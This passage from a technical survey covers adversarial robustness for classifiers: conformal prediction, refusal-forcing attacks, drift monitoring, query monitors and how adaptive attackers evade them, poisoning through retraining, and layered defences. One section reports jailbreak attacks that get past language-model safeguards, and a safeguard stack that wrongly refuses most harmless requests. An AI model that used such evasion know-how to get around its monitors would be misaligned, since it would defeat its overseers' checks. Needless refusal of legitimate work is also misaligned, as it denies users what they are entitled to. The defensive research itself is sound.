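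An attacked image does not come from the same source, so the guarantee no longer applies. PGD can push the correct class below the cutoff, and *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites tests in which standard attacks did this effectively. Robust versions lower the cutoff in advance to allow for this. Suppose the operator can prove that no change within the budget lowers any class's probability by more than 0.05. Reducing the cutoff from 0.08 to 0.03 then restores the guarantee, because every label in the clean image's set must also be in the attacked image's set. The proof can come from randomised smoothing or from a network built so that its outputs change slowly.

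This makes the sets larger. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the computation to a single noisy copy of each input, but its guarantee holds on average over the random noise, and an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) also provides a way to keep the ordinary sets and calculate how far an attack could reduce their 90% coverage, for every attack budget at once.

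Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attack the labelled images before computing the cutoff. Strengthening this simulated attack makes the prediction sets contain the right label more often under a real attack, and one simulated strength keeps that rate close to its target over a range of real attack strengths. Adversarially trained networks gave smaller sets. A simulated attack only approximates the worst case, so a proved bound is safer against an attacker who finds a better attack.

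Even a perfect guarantee ensures only that the prediction set contains the right label, which a set of all ten CIFAR-10 classes always does. An attacker who can't remove the right label can still try to add wrong ones until the system refuses to answer.

### Forcing the system to refuse

An attacker who wants a refusal runs PGD to make the highest probability as low as possible. This often takes a smaller change than causing a wrong answer. Suppose the system refuses any image within 2 colour steps of the boundary between two classes, and the attacker can move an image at most 8 steps. If an image starts 6 steps from the boundary, moving it 4 steps is enough to cause a refusal. Moving it the full 8 steps puts it 2 steps past the boundary, which still causes a refusal instead of a wrong answer.

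Most tests of refusal count every refusal of an altered image as a success. Chen and colleagues instead counted refusals of slightly altered images as failures. On MNIST, they found that a change of at most 0.02 could make CCAT refuse 99.3% of test images, even though it refused only 1.8% of unaltered ones. CCAT's training target helps explain this, since at a budget of 0.3 the target confidence in the correct class is only about 55% after a change of 0.02. On CIFAR-10, changes of 1.2 colour steps or less were enough to make CCAT refuse or misclassify every test image.

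Other ways of refusing are much less fragile. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with a threshold, counting refusals at up to 1.2 steps as failures raised the loss only from 50.0% to 50.1%. The loss for Chen and colleagues' neighbour check also stayed almost the same, but the check refuses many images with larger changes. On MNIST, with a penalty for refusals that shrinks steadily as the change grows, the neighbour check had a loss of 0.295, compared with 0.117 for a threshold on the same network.

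Forcing a classifier to refuse does the most harm when the operator has no good fallback. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that refuses to classify an altered speed-limit sign and needs a person to intervene. An attacker could also overwhelm human reviewers by submitting many images designed to be refused. An operator who adds a reject option therefore needs two attack tests, one for wrong answers that the system accepts and one for the smallest change that makes it refuse a legitimate input.

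## Monitoring for drift and for suspicious queries

An operator who keeps records of past inputs can sometimes spot an attack even when each input looks ordinary on its own. Drift monitoring checks for changes in the traffic as a whole, and query monitoring checks for an attacker's repeated attempts.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

A developer fits a classifier to pairs of inputs and labels. Later pairs can differ from these in several ways:

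- In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input does not. A photo platform experiences this when a popular new phone renders colours differently.
- In label shift, some classes become more or less common, while the images within each class look the same as before. Photographs of fireworks become more common at New Year.
- In concept drift, the correct label for the same input changes. If the platform bans pictures of knives, a photograph that was acceptable yesterday breaks the rules today.

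Only labelled data can reveal pure concept drift, because the inputs may look the same as before. Label shift is much easier to measure. Suppose a filter flags 90% of banned images and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones. When 1% of uploads are banned images, it flags 0.9% + 4.95% = 5.85% of all uploads. When 5% are, it flags 4.5% + 4.75% = 9.25%. The flag rate rises by 0.85 points for each extra point of banned content, so the operator can divide the 3.4-point rise by 0.85 to get the 4-point increase in banned content without labelling anything.

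The division assumes that the filter still catches 90% of banned images, but attackers try to lower that rate. If the extra 4% is all altered images that get past the filter, the flag rate falls from 5.85% to 5.65% while banned content grows fivefold.

### Measuring drift

A drift test compares a reference window, such as 10,000 held-out images from the same source as the training data, with a live window, such as yesterday's uploads. Whole images have too many dimensions for most tests to work well, so operators usually compare a few numbers computed from each one, which can be activations inside the network, class probabilities or just the predicted label.

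The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the values of a single number in a reference window and a live window. It finds the share of values below every possible cutoff in each window, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of reference images but only 52% of live ones have a "cat" probability below 0.1, and no other cutoff gives a wider gap, the statistic is 0.08. With 1,000 images in each window, chance produces a gap above about 0.061 only 5% of the time, so a gap of 0.08 counts as drift. A classifier with ten classes needs ten such tests. The usual Bonferroni correction sets the significance level of each at 0.5%, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%.

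Maximum mean discrepancy compares several numbers at once. The operator chooses a similarity function that equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, then computes

average similarity within the reference window + average similarity within the live window − 2 × average similarity between the windows

If both windows come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. The operator finds out how large a result chance can produce by pooling the two windows, splitting the pool at random many times and repeating the calculation for each split. The number of pairs grows with the square of the window size, from about 2 million for two windows of 1,000 to 200 million for two windows of 10,000.

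The population stability index, which is common in credit scoring, divides the range of a number into bins and adds up, over all bins,

(live share − reference share) × ln(live share ÷ reference share)

An index value below 0.1 is commonly treated as a negligible change and one above 0.25 as a serious change. The index measures the size of a change and ignores the number of inputs behind it. If a filter's flag rate rises from 10% to 11%, the index is only about 0.001, and it would not pass 0.1 until the rate reached about 21%. The index is useful for deciding whether a model needs replacing, but it is a poor way to find an attack that makes up 1% of the traffic.

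In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several kinds of drift test on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They altered the test images by adding noise, rotating and shifting them, removing images of one class, or applying the fast gradient sign method. In most experiments they altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They gave each method between 10 and 10,000 images and counted how often it reported drift at the 5% significance level. The table gives the average detection rate over all the alterations.

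| What the test compares | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixel values, one at a time | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Class probabilities, one at a time | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted labels only | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Accuracy of a network trained to tell live from reference images | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Features from an untrained network, with maximum mean discrepancy | 43% | 61% | Not run |

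Separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the class probabilities, which the classifier already produces, did best overall. Reducing these probabilities to a predicted label discards much of the evidence.

Images altered by the fast gradient sign method were fairly easy to detect. The test on class probabilities caught them in 43% of cases with 100 images and 83% with 1,000, but these averages include cases in which every image was adversarial. Across all the alterations, the test's detection rate with 1,000 images fell from 84% when every image was altered to 54% when a tenth were. Attackers on a busy service would usually account for far less than a tenth of the traffic.

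The attacks were also static. Rabanser and colleagues say that their approach is not a defence against worst-case attacks, since many inputs can produce the same class probabilities. An attacker can exploit this by matching the scores of legitimate images, as Tramèr and colleagues did against the defence in *The Odds Are Odd*.

A real change in the data may also be harmless. In the same study, the tests detected drift between MNIST's own training and test digits, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference did not harm the classifier. To separate harmful from harmless drift, the researchers trained a network to distinguish live images from reference images, labelled the live images it was most sure about, and measured the classifier's accuracy on those. This needs far fewer labels than labelling the whole live window.

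### Fifty attacks a day and a thousand

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 uploads a day and its filter normally flags 10% of them. Even if nothing changes, the daily rate varies by chance, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100,000), or about 0.095 percentage points. If the operator raises an alarm whenever the rate is more than three standard errors (about 0.28 points) from 10%, chance alone causes roughly one false alarm a year.

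Fifty adversarial uploads make up 0.05% of the day's total, so they can move the rate by at most 0.05 percentage points. That is about half a standard error, so the operator has no reason to notice. A thousand adversarial uploads can move the rate by up to one percentage point, which is more than ten standard errors.

How much attacks change the flag rate depends on how many of them the filter flags. If attacks make up a share a of uploads, and the filter flags a share q of them and normally flags a share p of all uploads, the rate changes by a × (q − p). For example, 1,000 attacks a day might make up 1% of uploads, with a filter that normally flags 10%. If the filter flags every attack, the rate rises by 1% × 90%, or 0.9 points. If it flags 30% of them, the rate rises by only 0.2 points, which is not enough for an alarm. If it flags none, the rate falls by 0.1 points, about one standard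 error. A test on the flag rate therefore detects a large campaign much more easily when the filter catches most of the attacks than when most get past it.

Tests on the class probabilities can do better, because a successful attack may still produce unusual scores, but they have a similar limit. With 100,000 images in each window, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a change at the 5% level only if the cumulative distributions of the two windows differ at some point by about 0.6 percentage points. A thousand attacks in one window can shift its distribution by up to one percentage point, but fifty can shift it by at most 0.05, well below the threshold.

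Real traffic also varies more than chance alone would explain. If weekends, holidays and news events normally move the flag rate by about half a point, even a 0.9-point rise is less than two standard deviations. A longer window reduces sampling noise but not this variation. Fifty flagged attacks a day for 100 days would raise the average rate by 0.045 points, nearly five standard errors if nothing else changed. By then the attacker would have sent 5,000 inputs, and ordinary changes in what people upload would probably have hidden the rise.

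Monitoring groups of traffic separately is often better. If the same fifty attacks come from new accounts, which send 1,000 of the day's uploads, they make up 5% of that group. If the filter catches them all, they raise the group's flag rate by 4.5 points, compared with a standard error of about 0.95 points. But an operator who watches 100 groups with a three-standard-error rule should expect about two false alarms a week.

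### Looking for runs of similar queries

Drift monitoring ignores who sent an input and what they sent before. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a monitor that uses this information. It works as follows:

1. A neural network called the similarity encoder converts each query into 256 numbers, which the monitor stores in the account's history.
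2. The monitor finds the 50 stored queries closest to the new one and averages their distances from it.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the monitor reports an attack. The operator closes the account, and the history starts again from empty.

The researchers trained the encoder to produce similar outputs for an image and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy of it, so that simple edits would not hide a run of queries. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would trigger it if the images arrived in random order.

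Two standard attacks succeeded every time despite the monitor. One took an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, while the other took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both triggered about one detection for every 51 queries, the fastest possible rate when the monitor needs 50 earlier queries to compare. The monitor therefore didn't stop these attacks, but it forced the attacker to open hundreds or thousands of accounts. The best adaptive attack, which disguised each query with another neural network, succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections on average.

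Even a low false positive rate per query can produce a high risk of a false alarm for a customer who submits many queries. If each query has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one alarm closes the account, a customer who submits 1,000 legitimate images has a 63% chance of losing the account.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, avoided this by rejecting suspicious queries and leaving the accounts open. They also kept one history for all accounts, because attackers can often open as many accounts as they like. Comparing each query with every earlier one then has to be fast, so Blacklight stores only a short fingerprint of each image. For a CIFAR-10 image:

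1. It rounds the colour values to steps of 50, which removes very small changes.
2. It takes every run of 20 consecutive values, 3,053 runs in all, and computes a hash of each. A hash is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The calculation includes a secret value, so an attacker cannot predict the result.
3. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the fingerprint.
4. It rejects the query if more than 25 of these match any stored fingerprint.

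Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it changes fewer than one of the 50 hashes. Two images from the same attack therefore tend to have nearly identical fingerprints, while unrelated photographs share very few hashes.

Blacklight detected every run of the five attacks that Li and colleagues tried on four datasets, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. It usually needed between two and seven queries to detect an attack, though it needed up to 48 for one slow attack. No attacker who carried on after being rejected succeeded within 100,000 queries. The operator has to clear the query history periodically, so an attacker could pause after each rejection until the next reset. With daily resets, the fastest attack would take about three years this way.

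Neither monitor helps when the attacker does not need to search on the live service. An attacker who builds the adversarial input on a surrogate model may send only one query. An attacker who will accept any misclassified photograph can submit different ones until one is misclassified, which should take about 13 attempts if the classifier is 92% accurate.

### Attackers who adapt to the monitor

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) repeated these tests with stronger attackers on four monitors, including Blacklight and the account-based design. Standard attacks again failed completely against Blacklight. The attackers were then allowed to adjust their queries in response to the monitor, since each rejection gives them some information about how similar two queries can be before the monitor rejects them. Success rates rose from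 near zero to near 100% for at least one attack on each dataset and monitor, in many cases with only a modest increase in the number of queries. Some newer attacks could also defeat the account-based monitor without disguising their queries, because they need so few that two or three accounts are enough.

A stricter threshold did not stop the attacks on Blacklight. When Feng and colleagues tried one, every attack they tested still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. On a service with 100,000 legitimate queries a day, that increase would mean 900 wrongly rejected queries instead of 200. Combining Blacklight with another monitor also failed to stop the attacks, since the attacker can treat the pair as a single system. Returning random answers instead of rejections would hide some information from the attacker, but a legitimate user who sent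 the same photograph twice could then get a wrong answer.

This trade-off probably has no complete solution. A monitor that treats widely spaced queries as similar will also treat some unrelated photographs as similar. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar et al., 2023) formalises this by proving upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of similarity measures. If users share one query history, the monitor may also mistake thousands of people uploading the same meme for an attack.

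A newer approach uses the model's scores as well as the similarity between queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) notes that an attacker chooses each query according to earlier answers, so the scores should follow a pattern over time. The monitor first groups similar queries using a loose threshold, then checks the scores within each group for such a pattern. The paper reports that it detected all the attack sequences with a false positive rate of at most 6%, while an existing monitor detected 97% with a false positive rate of 42%.

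The 42% is far above the rates earlier papers reported for ordinary images, so the legitimate sequences in this test were probably much harder to tell from attacks. Lee and colleagues give surveillance video as an example of legitimate traffic with many similar images, and argue that the scores of successive frames should be independent. That is doubtful, since consecutive frames usually show the same scene. Their monitor also withstood the attack by Feng and colleagues, but that attack was designed to evade similarity checks. A better test would use an attacker who also tries to hide the pattern in the scores.

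### Malware and spam

Malware authors and spammers change their files and messages in response to the filters that block them. Unlike ordinary drift, these changes tend to move towards a model's weak points, because attackers keep whatever gets through and abandon the rest. Attackers also have no perturbation budget in the usual sense, since a spam message can change completely as long as it still sells the product, and a malicious program can change as long as it still runs.

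Query monitoring has had limited success in tests on malware and text classifiers. Feng and colleagues tested four monitors, one of which protects a malware classifier. One attack succeeded against that monitor 91% of the time without adaptation, and three adaptive attacks reached 100%. These figures may overstate the danger, because the attacks altered a matrix of numbers built from the program's code, and a real attacker also needs the altered program to work. The Blacklight monitor reduced the success of a word-substitution attack on film reviews from 100% to 0%, but an adaptive version succeeded 78% of the time after changing about a fifth of the words.

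Operators rely heavily on retraining, but the correct labels it requires arrive late. A mail provider often learns that a message was spam only when users report it, and a security firm may need days to analyse a suspicious file. Suppose a filter catches 95% of spam on the date of its newest training data and loses half a point each day after that. If labels take 14 days, a newly retrained filter will catch only 88% on the day of release. An operator who measures performance on the latest labelled messages will also get results that are two weeks old.

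| Retraining | Label delay | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 14 days | 80.5% |
| Every 7 days | 14 days | 86.25% |
| Every day | 14 days | 87.75% |
| Every 7 days | 7 days | 89.75% |

In this example, going from monthly to weekly retraining helps a lot, but going from weekly to daily helps less than getting the labels a week sooner. Real declines are less regular, since a new campaign can cause a sudden drop.

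The labels are also a biased sample. Users report spam that reaches their inbox, but few of them search the spam folder for mistakes, so the operator learns more about missed spam than about wrongly blocked messages. The operator can correct this by having people label a random sample of all mail. If the sample contains 400 spam messages and the filter catches 90% of them, the standard error of the detection rate is 1.5 percentage points.

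Developers can also miss the decline if they shuffle two years of malware samples before dividing them into training and test sets, because the model is then tested on samples from the same campaigns it trained on. Training on the older samples and testing on the newer ones gives a more realistic estimate of performance after deployment.

### Retraining on data from attackers

An operator who retrains on live traffic lets attackers supply part of the training data. They can use it to poison the model, making it learn something false. The simplest way is to mislabel examples. For instance, spammers can open accounts and mark their own messages as legitimate. If the operator uses the filter's own decisions as labels, spammers do not need accounts, because every message that gets past the filter becomes another example of legitimate mail.

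An attacker can poison a classifier even when its training data is correctly labelled. Suppose a simple spam filter counts how often each word appears in 10,000 spam and 10,000 legitimate messages. The word "invoice" appears in 1% of the spam and 5% of the legitimate mail, so the filter treats it as evidence, by 5 to 1, that a message is legitimate. An attacker then sends 1,000 spam messages that all contain the word, and users correctly report them. The word now appears in 1,100 of 11,000 spam messages, or 10%, and becomes evidence for spam by 2 to 1. The filter starts to block real invoices, and the operator may have to weaken it because users complain.

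Limiting how much any one source can contribute makes this harder. If the operator keeps only 50 messages from each campaign, "invoice" appears in about 1.5% of spam and still favours a message being legitimate by more than 3 to 1. To get around the limit, the attacker has to make the messages look as if they came from many unrelated campaigns.

A similar problem affects drift monitoring when the reference window moves. In the example with 100,000 uploads a day, the difference in flag rate between one day and the next has a standard error of about 0.13 points. An attacker who raises the flag rate by 0.05 points a day will probably not trigger a three-standard-error alarm, even though the rate goes from 10% to 15% in 100 days. With a fixed reference rate of 10%, the increase would pass the alarm level within about a week. A fixed reference also produces more alarms from harmless changes, so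 it makes sense to keep both a fixed and a moving reference.

Before releasing a retrained model, the operator can compare it with the previous one on a fixed test set labelled by trusted people. This should reveal the damage in the "invoice" example, because the word appears in 5% of legitimate mail. The comparison is much less useful against poisoning aimed at a rare kind of input. If the target appears in only one in 10,000 legitimate messages, a test set of 10,000 will contain about one example and may contain none.

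## What stacking defences adds

The common argument for stacking defences is that an attack has to get past every layer, so the layers' miss rates multiply. If two layers each let through 10% of attacks, only 1% should get past both. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, makes this calculation. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) recounts how AI developers appeal to the same idea under the name "defence in depth". The usual picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices whose holes rarely line up.

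Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the miss rate of the whole stack only if the layers fail independently, meaning that an attack that has passed one layer is no more likely than any other to pass the next. Layers often don't fail independently, and an attacker who knows the stack will look for inputs that fool several layers at once.

### The residual for two layers

Let p1 and p2 be the shares of attacks that two layers miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, and 1 if the layers always miss the same attacks. When both layers judge the same inputs, the residual attack success is exactly

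residual = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

This follows from the definition of correlation. If each attack scores 1 for a layer that misses it and 0 for a layer that catches it, the average product of the two layers' scores is the share of attacks that both miss. This average equals the product of the two average scores plus the covariance, which is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

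If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the misses have a correlation ρ of 0.5, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.055, or 5.5%, where 0.3 is the standard deviation of each layer's misses. The second layer still stops 45% of the attacks that the first one missed, but 5.5 times as many get through as when the misses are independent.

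*CivicShield* acknowledges that its layers that rely on the meaning of a message tend to fail together, and it adjusts for this with a "correlation factor". This factor differs from the ρ in the identity. For two layers that each miss 10%, a correlation factor of 0.5 gives a residual of 3.2%, while a ρ of 0.5 gives 5.5%.

The correlation can also mislead when the layers' miss rates differ. Suppose a strong layer misses 2% of attacks and a weak one misses 40%, including everything the strong one misses. The weak layer adds nothing, yet ρ is only about 0.17. An operator should therefore measure the joint miss rate directly. In the best case, each layer catches everything the other misses, and ρ is negative. For two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, ρ is then about −0.11 and the residual miss rate is zero.

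### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Defence | Residual per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer that misses 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| Two such layers, ρ = 0.5 | 5.5% | 43% | 99.7% |
| Two such layers, independent | 1% | 10% | 63% |

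Even the independent pair will probably fail against an attacker who tries 100 times. Keeping the risk over 100 attempts below 5% requires that no more than about 0.05% of attempts get past every layer. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would still leave a risk of 9.5%, and four would reduce it to 1%.

Real attempts are not independent. A system without randomness gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, so resubmitting that image does not help. An attacker who changes the image after each rejection can learn from the answers and succeed more often than the table shows. The table is most accurate for people who send many unrelated attempts without studying the system.

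### False positives also accumulate

If any layer can reject an input, a legitimate input has to pass all of them. Three layers that each have a false positive rate of 1% together reject between 1% of legitimate inputs, if they all reject the same ones, and 3%, if their mistakes never overlap. If their mistakes are independent, the total is 2.97%. Overlap in the layers' false positives therefore lowers the total, although overlap in the attacks they miss lets more attacks through.

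An operator who can accept a total false positive rate of only 1% has to make each layer more lenient. Suppose a detector gives legitimate inputs scores that follow a standard bell curve, and gives attacks scores that are three standard deviations higher on average. At a 1% false positive rate, it misses about 25% of attacks. If three such detectors have false positives that do not overlap, each can have a rate of only 0.33%, and each then misses about 39% of attacks. The stack misses about 6% if their misses are independent, but 39% if they all miss the same attacks, which is worse than using a single detector.

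### Three combinations of weak defences

He et al. (2017) tested whether several weak defences could make a strong one. They drew 100 test images from each dataset, kept those that the model classified correctly, and attacked each defence with full knowledge of how it worked. They measured the average L2 distance between the original and altered images. A good combination should force the attacker to make much larger changes than any of its components does alone.

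Two of the combinations had components designed to work together: a version of the feature-squeezing detector that used only colour reduction and smoothing, and an ensemble of specialists for MNIST. In the ensemble, a general classifier covers all ten digits, and 20 specialists cover subsets chosen by which digits each digit tends to be misclassified as under attack. The system is fully confident only if the general classifier and every specialist whose subset includes the winning digit agree on it. The ensemble was built on the assumption that an attacker would not manage to fool all of these classifiers at once.

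The last combination, tested on CIFAR-10, used three of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner had evaded one at a time: the separate detector network, the network that reads the classifier's internal signals, and the measure of how far those signals are from the ones training images produce. It rejected an image if any of the three flagged it.

| Combination | Dataset | No defence | Strongest component alone | Combination |
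|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 (fewer colours) | 0.601 |
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 (fewer colours) | 4.76 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | Not measured | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | No figure given | 0.18 |

The attacks succeeded against every combination, with changes that He and colleagues describe as small or imperceptible. Smoothing did not help on CIFAR-10, where the attacker needed an average change of 0.205 against it, slightly less than with no defence. The feature-squeezing detector's average disagreement score was lower for the attacked CIFAR-10 images (0.168) than for the unaltered photographs (0.225), so the attacked images did not stand out as unusual.

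Oddly, the full detector on CIFAR-10 was easier to beat than colour reduction alone. An image that passes the detector must get similar scores before and after colour reduction, so both versions should usually fool the classifier. The 0.945 for colour reduction alone is therefore probably too high. That attack had no useful gradient and relied on chancing upon images that still fooled the classifier after rounding, so a better search might have found smaller changes.

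The specialists raised the change an attacker had to make by 81%, the largest improvement over an undefended network apart from feature squeezing. They were weaker on the mistakes they were meant to catch, with an average change of only 1.86 when the attacker's randomly chosen target was a digit often confused with the true one.

He and colleagues also tested transfer among the three detectors by building images to beat each one alone and checking how often the same images beat the others.

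| Images built to beat | Also beat the separate network | Also beat the internal-signal network | Also beat the distance measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Internal-signal network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Distance measure | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The distance measure was nearly redundant, since it missed at least 92% of the images built for the other two detectors. The two networks each caught about half of the images built for the other, which would be a real gain against an attacker who knew about only one of them. He and colleagues suggest that combining the detectors may have helped so little because of transfer, where images built to beat one detector also beat another. That can only be part of the explanation, because the attacker who targeted all three at once succeeded every time, even though transfer in some directions was below 25%. Such an attacker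 only needs to find an image that beats all three, even if most images that beat one detector fail against the others.

Every component in these combinations was weak against an adaptive attacker, so the results don't show what happens when one layer is strong. The measure also misses some protection. Because the average change was 0.601, some images needed more than 0.5, the usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10, and an attacker held to that budget would have failed on them.

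### Seven safeguards around a language model

More recent evidence comes from language models, text-generating programs that developers train to refuse harmful requests. Operators often surround them with safeguards, several of which are classifiers. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected model, and repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily. The attacks tried to make the model answer 100 harmful requests.

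The seven safeguards were:

- a filter that blocks text the model finds improbable;
- a simple statistic that looks for odd strings;
- two probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal signals at different depths;
- a guard model, a separate network trained to recognise harmful requests and answers;
- an instruction that encourages the model to refuse;
- an aggregator that runs several slightly altered copies of the request and takes a majority vote.

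Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the same requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker builds a new input for each. The second is whether two safeguards miss the same input, which the identity for ρ describes. The third is how often an attack on the whole stack succeeds. None of them determines the others. For example, an attacker might beat each of two safeguards on every request, but with inputs that the other safeguard would have caught.

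To find out how much agreement to expect from the attack alone, the researchers ran it three times against the model with no safeguards. The successes in any two runs had an average correlation of 0.620. The 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. No pair stood out, because the highest was only 0.026 above the no-defence figure, which varied by 0.094 between runs. The safeguards still did not fail independently, partly because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards.

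On 800 inputs that every safeguard received, the improbable-text filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1.000, but only because neither blocked anything. Two other safeguards blocked 7 and 30 of the inputs. The filter had blocked every input from a different, cruder attack, so its effectiveness depended almost entirely on the attack.

The guard model was the exception, cutting attack success from 74% to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried another kind of attack, which tested about a thirtieth as many candidate inputs. It succeeded in 19% of attempts against the guard model and 22% with no safeguard, so the guard made little difference. An operator who had tested only the first attack would have thought the guard model nearly sufficient on its own.

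For the third quantity, they attacked several stacks as complete systems and compared the results with a prediction from the separate tests. The prediction was the share of requests on which the attack had beaten every defence in the stack individually.

| Stack | Strongest member alone | Predicted | Attacked as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
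| Improbable-text filter and odd-string statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Odd-string statistic and aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |

Six safeguards together outperformed the strongest single one by about seven points, but no pair did. Adding these six to the guard model made no measurable difference.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the safeguards. For the pairs, much of the gap probably comes from chance in the attack. Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded in 74% of attempts, and the outcomes of two runs had a correlation of 0.620. The identity then gives 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67%, as the share of requests on which both runs succeed. This is close to the prediction for the inactive pairs, although the calculation includes no defence. An operator who combines separate tests in this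 way credits the stack with stopping attacks that failed by chance, and a real attacker can run the attack again.

The stack also refused far more legitimate requests than expected. Of 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested separately, but the full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the safeguards change how the model produces its answer, and their effects combined in ways that the separate tests could not show. The guard model alone had a false refusal rate of 26%, so the other six safeguards raised it by 57 points without a measurable gain in security.

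These harmless requests had been written to resemble the harmful ones, so false refusals would probably be rarer in ordinary traffic. The experiment also used two small models from 2023, a single set of requests, and automated graders that often disagreed. On Llama-2, the stack without the guard model let through 6.3% of attacks, again more than the predicted 1.3%, and did no better than its strongest defence alone. Llama-2 already refused half of the harmless requests with no safeguards, so testing on it could reveal little about how safeguards affect false refusals.

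### Adversarial training with a detector

Some combinations start from a layer that already has some strength. *Deep Latent Defence* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) adds a detector to an adversarially trained network. For each input, the detector uses the network's internal signals at its early stages to find the ten most similar training images. It flags the input if too many of these belong to a different class from the one the network predicts. For example, it should flag an image whose early signals resemble those of cats but which the network classifies as a dog.

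The system counted as robust on an attacked image if it either classified the image correctly or flagged it. The table compares its robustness with the accuracy of the adversarially trained network alone.

| Attack | MNIST, network alone | MNIST, with detector | SVHN, network alone | SVHN, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.64% | 98.40% | 65.56% | 94.59% |
| PGD | 91.20% | 97.56% | 22.59% | 79.69% |
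| An L2 attack | 11.73% | 96.10% | 3.24% | 99.41% |
| Adaptive attack, L∞ | 92.65% | 95.62% | 28.89% | 51.32% |

The L2 attack shows why combining defences is appealing. The network had been trained only on L∞ perturbations and had little resistance to L2 ones, but the detector caught nearly all of them. This is the most impressive result in the table but also the least tested, because the L2 attack was not designed to evade the detector and the adaptive attack was limited to L∞ perturbations.

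The adaptive attack made the network misclassify each image while moving its internal signals towards the centre of the wrong class. On SVHN it cut the detector's contribution from 57 percentage points to 22, with a false positive rate of 10.02%, compared with about 2% on MNIST. Flagging 10% of images at random would have contributed about 7 points, so the detector still added more than random flagging would have. On MNIST, where adversarial training already worked well, the gain was only 3 points.

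Zizzo and colleagues designed the adaptive attack themselves, and a better one might reduce the gain further. The detector's search for similar images has no gradient, so they used the distance to the centre of a class instead. On SVHN, the adaptive attack also fooled the network less often than plain PGD did. An attacker could try both on each image and keep whichever worked, which can only lower the 51.32%.

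Other tests of adversarial training with an added layer have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues added a check for whether the classifier's answer changes on nearby inputs, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine points under their own attacks. ME-Net lowered robust accuracy, and the gains from MeanSparse disappeared under an adapted attack. *Learning to Verify* (2026) trains a separate verifier against attacks that try to fool the classifier and the verifier together. Its test runs AutoAttack and then refines the results with PGD aimed at the verifier, which is suitable, but the inventors ran it themselves. Most of the combinations that help have been attacked only by their inventors.

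A second layer can turn a mistake by the first into a new one. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds a correction step to an existing detector, which attacks each flagged image again to push it back to its original class. If the detector has wrongly flagged a legitimate image, the correction turns it into an adversarial input. In one configuration, the detector wrongly flagged 14% of legitimate CIFAR-10 images.

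In *Landseer*, Sharma, Agbozo and colleagues (2026) found that the order of the layers also matters. They ran more than 700 combinations of published defences on CIFAR-10, including defences for privacy, fairness and ownership as well as robustness. Some defences interfered with others only in a particular order, which testing them in pairs might miss. Their framework takes its attacks from the individual defences and assumes that combining defences creates no new kind of attack. It is good at finding conflicts, but it therefore cannot show that a combination would withstand an attacker who targets that combination.

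### Shared causes of failure

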